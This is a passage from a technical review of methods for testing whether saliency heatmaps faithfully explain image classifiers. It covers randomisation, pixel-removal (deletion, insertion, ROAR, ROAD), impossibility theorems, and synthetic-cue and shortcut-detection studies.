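The entropy test has a weakness that may explain guided backpropagation's rise. With trained weights, the method's picture leaves out background and texture. Random weights bring them back, which could increase the entropy. The method would then score well because its picture had become a more complete copy of the photograph.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The entropy test scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, often narrowly. Neither test is reliable enough to rank explanation methods whose scores are close.

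The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the weight test among the standard measures of fidelity, along with an opposite test. In that test, Kindermans and colleagues change a network without changing its behaviour, so the heatmap should also stay the same. The weight test cannot detect heatmaps that change when the network's behaviour does not. VisualBackProp has this flaw because its heatmap depends on the scale of each feature map.

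### Results on newer methods and vision transformers

A clear failure still counts heavily against a method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports such a failure for SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP that handles positive and negative parts of the network separately. Randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 barely changed the heatmaps, which had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity is to be expected under Binder and colleagues' argument, since the convolutional layers were intact. But the last three layers turn the features into classes, so a heatmap that hardly responds to them cannot explain how the network chose its answer, though it might still show what the convolutional layers detect.

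Passing these tests shows much less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a faithful heatmap with the sign of every score reversed would be wrong about every pixel that matters, but it would change just as much as the original when the weights were randomised.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that explains its answer by scoring parts of the object and pairs of parts. The paper randomises the vectors that represent the classes and compares the scores on 200 images. On photographs of birds, the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0 and accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the results for aircraft were almost the same. The test adds little, because the scores add up to the logit by design and could hardly have stayed the same once the logits were random. Their exact sum is stronger evidence that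 the scores reflect the model's calculation.

For vision transformers, as for convolutional networks, the result of the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer for medical images that produces its own heatmap. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity with the original heatmap was 0.963, which suggests a failure, but the rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth heatmaps with no negative scores. For example, (5, 6, 7, 8) and (8, 7, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.94 although they rank the patches in opposite orders.

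*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a milder version of this problem. Randomising the classification layer of its transformer reduced the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary correlation. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomisation destroyed the heatmaps of another transformer, DeiT-small, but supports this with example images, in which small similarities are hard to judge.

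Whether a heatmap appears to pass the test can also depend on which layer is randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the test to heatmaps that explain the distance between two embeddings, using pictures of a bee and a fly. Randomising any one of three layers reduced the rank correlation to about 0.1, but randomising the fourth left it at 0.92.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks, including two vision transformers, on X-rays and photographs of pets. Networks that started from pretrained weights generally had heatmaps that depended more on what the networks had learned, but those heatmaps were not consistently better at matching the regions where people had marked the disease or the animal.

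## Removing pixels to test a heatmap

A randomisation test can show that a heatmap ignores the network's weights, but not that it marks the right pixels. Pixel-removal tests check the marked pixels more directly. If a heatmap is faithful, removing the regions it scores highest should change the network's output more than removing other regions. This resembles the grey-square occlusion test, except that the heatmap sets the order in which pixels are removed. It is difficult to decide what should replace the removed pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven heatmap methods on breast scans and found that this choice can determine whether a heatmap looks better than chance.

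### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual tests come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Deletion starts with the full image, removes pixels from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, and records the probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. If p₀ is the probability at the start and pₙ the probability after n of N equal steps, the score is the area under the curve:

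A = (1/N) Σ (pₙ₋₁ + pₙ)/2, summed over n from 1 to N.

A good heatmap has a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early.

For example, suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a dog's head, its legs, some grass and the sky. One heatmap ranks them in that order. Another ranks the grass first, then the head, the legs and the sky.

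| Test | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, grass first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, head first | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, grass first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.525 |

The heatmap that ranks the head first does better on both tests. If the network had relied on the grass, the other heatmap would have done better, even though it looks worse to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test whose scores depend on what the network relies on, unlike comparisons with hand-drawn boxes.

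They used different fillings for the two tests. For insertion they chose a blurred background, because a patch pasted onto a blank one can create a misleading shape, such as an oval that the network classifies as a balloon. For deletion they chose a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they also mean that a score can't be interpreted without knowing the filling. The blurred background raised the insertion scores of every method they tested.

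Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests together with a heatmap method, also called RISE. The method hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. On a ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. Some of this lead may come from the fact that RISE, like the tests, works by hiding parts of the image.

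Deletion and insertion can also rank heatmaps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. Deletion starts from the original image, where removing a few important pixels may be enough to change the model's answer. Insertion starts from an image that is far from any real photograph, so restoring some of the surroundings also helps.

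A heatmap can get a good insertion score without explaining the class. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. DeconvNet scored between 0.17 and 0.31 and beat a random heatmap on all four networks, although its pictures barely change with the class. Heatmaps from the occlusion test scored below the random one on three networks. Restoring the pixels that stand out probably helps a network recognise an object, even when the heatmap is unrelated to the chosen class.

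### Damaged images and retraining

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph full of grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because of the patches rather than the loss of the pixels they replaced.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the normal images correctly but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

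Hooker and colleagues tested heatmap methods with ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR scores every pixel in the training and test images with a heatmap method, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the heatmap method. They trained five networks for each setting, on three sets of photographs.

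They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

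On photographs, the gradient map, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than an edge detector or a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse than the random choice. SmoothGrad's averaging didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

The basic methods' poor result may come partly from how their heatmaps scatter the important pixels. If a heatmap marks every second pixel of a dog's head, a retrained network can still recognise the head from the pixels in between. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels from all over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports more direct evidence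 from CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's heatmaps improved their ROAR result to a level similar to Grad-CAM's. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so ROAR partly measures how closely the marked pixels lie together.

Retraining also changes what is tested, because the new network may use different evidence from the old one. Suppose a network recognises trains only by their tracks. A faithful heatmap marks the tracks, and ROAR removes them. The new network can learn to recognise the trains themselves, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. ROAR is therefore better at confirming that a heatmap found useful pixels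 than at showing that it did not.

### Filling the holes more naturally

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining, which is that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. For example, if the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good heatmap marks the object, so the hole appears on the same side. A retrained network can learn to infer the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which counts against the heatmap even though it is good.

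To find out how much this matters, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels a heatmap method would remove. For one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy without seeing any of the photographs, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after removal. Then

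I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The middle term is what the mask reveals about the class. The last term offsets the middle one, but shrinks to zero if the mask is easy to recover from the image, as it is when all the removed pixels are filled with the same colour.

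Their solution, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 to each of the four at its corners. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

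This made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. With a constant filling, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became less necessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15. Testing one method without retraining took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

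A natural filling matters because a pixel can be "absent" in two senses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes replacing missing features with reference values, regardless of the rest of the input, from averaging the model's output over values that are plausible given the remaining features. The two agree only when features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, as Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10.

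ROAD comes closer to the second meaning but doesn't fully satisfy it. Averaging neighbouring pixels can restore a missing speck, but it replaces a dog's missing head with a smooth smear that no camera would produce. A correlation of 0.61 also leaves considerable disagreement between the two removal orders, though Rong and colleagues point out that the orders may measure different skills, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding the most important ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that blurriness biases the results of both ROAR and ROAD, so ROAD's more natural filling has not removed the advantage of smooth heatmaps.

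### Seven heatmap methods on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from a public competition, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They divided the scans by patient, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their model uses DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, to extract features from each two-dimensional slice of a scan, and a second transformer to combine them into one prediction. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly and was best at recognising malignant ones.

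Two of the heatmap methods use only the transformer's attention weights, so their heatmaps don't depend on the class. Last-layer attention shows the weights in the final layer, and attention rollout combines the weights of all layers to estimate how information flows from the patches to the output. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with the derivatives of a class score in different ways. The remaining two methods, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, are applied to patch vectors instead of feature maps.

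The researchers removed patches in four ways. They made them black or white, using values more extreme than any in the test scans, or filled them with the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth way, attention masking, blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer's attention layers, so that the network computes its answer without them and no filling is necessary. These are the deletion scores for four of the class-specific methods and for a random order, where lower is better:

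| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps were hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead over the random order grew from 0.008 to 0.176. A test with only black patches would have made all of these heatmaps look nearly worthless. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the patches' unnatural values. The scores of about 0.35 fit that explanation because they are close to one third, the average confidence expected over three classes if the network gave the same output for every scan. The first few black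 patches probably disrupted the network's output so much that the order of the remaining patches no longer mattered.

They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but the table shows a weaker dependence. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places in all four settings, and HiResCAM was always last of the four methods. Mainly, their distance from the random order changed. The ranking shifted more between kinds of test. HiResCAM was behind Grad-SAM on the full deletion curve, but ahead of it over the first 30% of patches (0.133 against 0.142) and on insertion (0.583 against 0.525). With only 116 test scans, the confidence intervals overlap in all of these comparisons. GMAR's position is also uncertain, since the paper gives two scores for it under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445.

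Poolpol and colleagues also question comparisons between class-specific and class-independent heatmaps. They made a class-independent version of each gradient-based method by averaging its heatmaps over the three classes, using absolute derivatives. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 of plain last-layer attention and close to the 0.512 of a random order. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using the class. They admit that the averaging is crude, and it may have damaged Grad-CAM in other ways. Using the class is also a fair advantage when a doctor wants to know why the model classified an image as malignant, because that explanation has to be specific to the class.

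They recommend attention masking for vision transformers, and comparing class-specific heatmaps separately from class-independent ones. They also advise measuring the faithfulness of heatmaps before clinicians interpret them, and not treating clinical plausibility as a substitute. Recommending attention masking is reasonable, though their evidence for it is indirect. It separated the methods most clearly, but a wide separation does not prove that the ranking is right. A scan with half its patches missing is still unlike the scans in the training set. Attention masking also requires attention layers, so it cannot be used with an ordinary convolutional network. The results come from one task and one model of moderate accuracy.

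A heatmap's appearance was a poor guide to its method's scores. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant scan, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's heatmap was the most diffuse, yet over the whole test set Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and tied for the best deletion score. Diffuse heatmaps tend to score better on insertion, so that result alone would mean little. Grad-CAM's deletion score is more convincing because that test tends to reward sharp heatmaps.

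Even a heatmap that passes these tests may not show what a user most needs to know. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network on 10,874 images of 38 hand signs, and it was right 96.37% of the time. To find out whether it relied on the hand or on the classroom behind it, they made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, and checked them with deletion, insertion and weight randomisation. They conclude that the predictions rely on the signing hand. But when they kept six of the 36 signers out of the training data, accuracy on those six was only 85.18%. The network may therefore have learned details of particular people's hands, which a heatmap centred on the hand would not show.

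### Measures that reverse each other's rankings

Tests would still disagree somewhat even if researchers could remove pixels perfectly, because the tests do not all measure the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that for any two of three common measures, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite orders. They call such measures rank-non-equivalent.

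Two of the three come from research on text but apply equally to image regions. Write s(x) for the model's probability for its chosen class. Sufficiency is s(x) minus the probability when only the highlighted region remains, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the probability when the highlighted region is gone, and higher is better. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph that shows a head, legs and a tail. One explanation highlights the head and the other the legs:

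| Highlighted region | Probability with only this region | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Legs | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The head is the better explanation by sufficiency, and the legs are better by comprehensiveness. Both measures are valid. The head alone preserves much of the model's score, but the legs and tail together can make up for its removal, whereas the head and tail do not fully make up for missing legs. Insertion and deletion can disagree for the same reason.

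The third measure, infidelity, uses the sizes of the heatmap scores as well as their order. If φ is the list of scores and I a random change subtracted from the image, infidelity is the average of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Infidelity is low when a heatmap's scores correctly predict how far the output falls. Doubling every score would change the infidelity but not the deletion score.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so they have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Their own example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit, which has to give the principal reasons. The same reasoning applies to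 the breast scans, where the right test depends on what the radiologist wants to know. Removing a marked region tests whether the diagnosis depends on it, while keeping only that region tests whether it would have been enough for the diagnosis.

Researchers introducing new heatmap methods now often report several measures and treat each with some caution. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report deletion and insertion together with randomisation tests and measures of how well the heatmap locates the target. They warn that removal tests use inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and that a heatmap can locate the target well without being faithful. Reporting several measures is more informative than reporting one, but it leaves open which to trust when they conflict.

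### What theory rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

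Suppose a user has the score of one pixel and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the pixel gets slightly brighter. For Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and a model that depends on this pixel alone, the score is f(x) − f(0). Let the pixel's value be 0.5 and consider two models:

- Model A is f(t) = 2t, which gives 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 0.5.
- Model B rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1.2 at t = 0.4, then falls by 0.2 for every further 0.1, so it also gives 1 at t = 0.5.

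The score is 1 for both models. Brightening the pixel raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, but the user cannot tell from the score which model they have.

The theorem generalizes this. Let a be the user's lowest chance of being right across models whose output rises, and b the lowest chance across models whose output falls. Then a + b is at most 1 for any rule the user applies to the score, and tossing a coin also achieves 1. The same holds for other questions about small changes, such as whether the pixel affects the output at all. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that, for any given behaviour near the input, the possible models include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough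 ReLU networks meet this last condition.

The theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of methods that have two particular properties, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Other papers sometimes overstate it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as showing that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both of the properties it concerns. The theorem does not cover the gradient map, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for detecting sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It also does not cover Grad-CAM or DeconvNet, because neither is complete.

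The theorem also concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including some on convolutional networks for images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the heatmap score predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, were all close to random guessing. This is strong evidence against reading a heatmap one pixel at a time, but weaker evidence against reading it by region, as people usually do. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments tested only individual pixels.

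The theorem also concerns small changes to the input, whereas deleting a pixel is a large change. In the example, setting the pixel to black lowers the output of both models by 1, exactly as the score predicts. When many pixels interact, the match is no longer exact, but a heatmap can still help predict the effect of removing pixels even if it is useless for predicting the effect of a slight change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. For images, this again raises the problem of choosing realistic alterations.

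Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that such properties leave little freedom in choosing a method. They add the requirement that a feature with no effect on the model gets a score of zero. For a smooth model, any method that meets all three requirements must score each feature as the derivative times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear, but grows with the number of features. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so for images the bound may be too loose to be of much use.

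In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the model's importance scores, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. They proved that no ranking can be all three when, for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model relies more on one and some other model relies more on the other. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" differently.)

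A complete ranking must put one of two such features, j and k, above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But some model relies more on k, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. A computer has checked this proof. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, though these results come mostly from tabular data, not images. For neural networks, the paper derives the disagreement between models that the proof requires only by assuming that training makes one feature in each group dominant.

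Images have correlated features, as the figure of 0.89 for adjacent pixels shows. Even so, the theorem does not invalidate an ordinary heatmap, which explains only one network's output for one image. A fixed ranking of pixel positions would also mean little for photographs, since a dog may appear anywhere in the frame. The theorem matters when someone uses a heatmap to draw conclusions about the world rather than the model. If two signs of a disease usually occur together, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, so a single network's heatmaps cannot show which sign is more important for diagnosis.

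Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging scores across many retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. For a single image, a similar remedy is to score groups of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can avoid the problem. On this view, a heatmap that gives one score to a dog's whole ear is safer than one that ranks the pixels within it.

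## Planting a known cue and looking for it in the heatmap

Pixel-removal tests have no correct heatmap to compare with. Researchers can create one by planting a cue that determines the class in a known region of each image. They then train a network on these images and check whether the heatmap highlights that region. *Unifying VXAI* counts 50 works that test explanations on synthetic data and 69 that compare them with human annotations. Synthetic data can test faithfulness if each label has only one possible reason, whereas human annotations test plausibility.

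The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple version. Every training image of a car has a white marker of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner, and no image of a cat has one. Accuracy on images with and without the marker shows whether the network learned to use it:

| Network | Accuracy on unmarked images | Accuracy on marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 86.5% | 83.5% |
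| Trained on marked cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The second network loses 35 percentage points without the marker, so it clearly relies on it. Its gradient map was brightest at the marker on 96% of marked images, and its Grad-CAM map on 100%.

The accuracy check is essential because a network may ignore a cue that researchers meant it to use. A faithful heatmap would then leave the cue dark and fail the test unfairly. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's output. They argue that an explanation should match the model's output even when the model relies on the wrong features. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that a trained model may not use the features its training data were built around, and recommends testing heatmaps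 on models built by hand.

### Selecting the features behind each class

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, introduced a heatmap method and what they believed to be the first dataset designed for testing such methods. Their method builds on DeconvNet but selects features by their relation to each class, whereas DeconvNet draws whichever feature the user picks, even one with little influence on the network's answer.

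They record how strongly each filter responds to each training image, in every layer except the last ones, and fit a linear model that predicts the class from these responses. Let X hold the responses, with one column per image, let L mark each image's class, and let W hold the weights of the linear model. They minimise

‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with Σ|w| ≤ μ for each class.

The limit μ on the total size of a class's weights forces most of them to zero. With μ = 10, between 46 and 248 features remained, depending on the dataset.

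To explain a prediction, the method multiplies each feature's response by its weight for the predicted class and draws the features with the largest products. Suppose three features respond with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and their weights for "cat" are 0.8, 0 and 0.5. The products are 0.16, 0 and 0.30, so the method draws the third feature, although the second is the most active. It draws each feature separately by guided backpropagation. Pictures made by guided backpropagation tend to look alike for every class, but this method avoids that problem because the class affects which features it draws.

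The weights come from the fitted model, not the network, so a selected feature might occur with a class without affecting the network's output. Oramas and colleagues checked this by setting all the selected filters to zero. This lowered accuracy more than removing random filters from the same layers did, and the drop was larger still when the selection included fully connected layers. The selected features therefore matter as a group, but the test doesn't show that the few features drawn for one image determined its predicted class.

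They also removed the grid pattern that strides leave in DeconvNet pictures. Take a row of nine pixels and the filter (1, 1, 1). With a stride of 2, the convolution has four outputs, and sending four ones back through the transposed convolution gives

(1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1).

The alternating values come from the stride and have nothing to do with the image. With a stride of 1, the same convolution would have seven outputs. Oramas and colleagues therefore stretch the four values to seven by copying neighbours, then go back with a stride of 1, which gives

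(1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1).

The repair removes the grid, which makes the picture easier to read. But the operation is no longer the transpose of the network's own convolution, and the picture is not necessarily more faithful.

### Scores on synthetic flowers

The an8Flower dataset consists of computer-generated images of a plant. One version has six classes, which differ in the colour of a single part. Another has twelve, which differ in colour and in whether that colour appears on the flower or the stem. Oramas and colleagues rendered 40 views of each class, then cropped and rotated them to get 1,000 images per class. Each image has a mask marking the region that distinguishes the classes.

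To score a heatmap, they kept the pixels above a threshold and divided the area shared with the mask by the area covered by either. They repeated this for a range of thresholds and took the area under the resulting curve. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, give these scores in percent:

| Method | Six classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
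| Selected features, enlarged feature maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Selected features, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Selected features, guided backpropagation with stride repair | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 | 19.7 |

The full method scored best on both versions. The stride repair added only 1.2 and 1.3 points, about as much as the scores varied between the five test rounds. Every method that uses guided backpropagation beat every method that does not, whether or not it selected features. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect how sharp the heatmaps are, since a blurry one spills over the edges of a thin stem.

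The masks also show where the classes differ, not which pixels the network used. In the six-class version, a network has to use the coloured part to classify correctly, but a small patch of it would be enough. If the mask has 100 pixels and the network uses only 25 of them, a perfectly faithful heatmap scores 0.25.

### Can people spot a faulty model?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested heatmaps as a tool for finding faults. They placed birds on photographs of sky and dogs on photographs of bamboo forest, and trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. To check that it had learned the backgrounds, they showed it backgrounds with no animals. The network still gave the class paired with the background 97% of the time.

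They used SSIM to compare heatmaps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer. The strict version puts all importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, scored 0.06 and 0.08. The looser version weights the background by the method's own heatmap for the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this version, with VarGrad highest, but the comparison is partly circular because the correct answer depends on the method being scored.

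Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal when a network relies on the background. One reason for caution is that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation scored 0.60 and 0.58 on the strict version, close to most other methods, even though their pictures largely redraw the input, including the background. Showing the same images to a network that ignores backgrounds would be a useful control.

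Heatmaps did worse at revealing other faults. After the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, heatmaps for those images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99 with heatmaps from a correctly trained network, where 1 means identical. Scrambling the upper layers of VGG-16 barely changed the DeconvNet pictures, just as the 2018 weight test had found for guided backpropagation.

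In a study with 54 participants, each person played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
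| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the network that relied on the background. Most said its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in an unfamiliar field, where they cannot easily tell whether a prediction is right.

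### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts that are harder to notice than a background filling most of the image. They asked whether explanations reveal such shortcuts to someone who does not already suspect them. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In each task they tied one class to a cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

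A spurious score measured whether a network relied on the cue. Among images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class, the score is the share that switch to that class when the cue is added. If 180 of 200 X-rays switch when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

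These are the average SSIM scores for hand X-rays with the hospital tag as the cue:

| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's heatmap of a tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks' heatmaps of an untagged image, against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

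Guided backpropagation matched the tag best when the network relied on it. But the normal networks' heatmaps also matched the tag fairly well, so an engineer could easily conclude that a normal network was using it. On dog photographs the difference almost disappeared, with SSIM scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal ones. SSIM may exaggerate this problem, since a mostly dark heatmap resembles a mostly dark mask even if it misses the tag.

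The last row of the table covers the case where an engineer has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps for faulty and normal networks, so it gave no warning. The other methods' heatmaps did differ between the two, with similarity scores below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But this difference is of little practical use, because an engineer rarely has a normal copy of the network for comparison, and the heatmap of an untagged image may contain nothing that suggests a hospital tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also studies unsuspected cues and argues that some explanations may detect them effectively.

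Blur was harder to detect even for someone who knew about it. Across the three tasks, the faulty networks' heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against the correct region.

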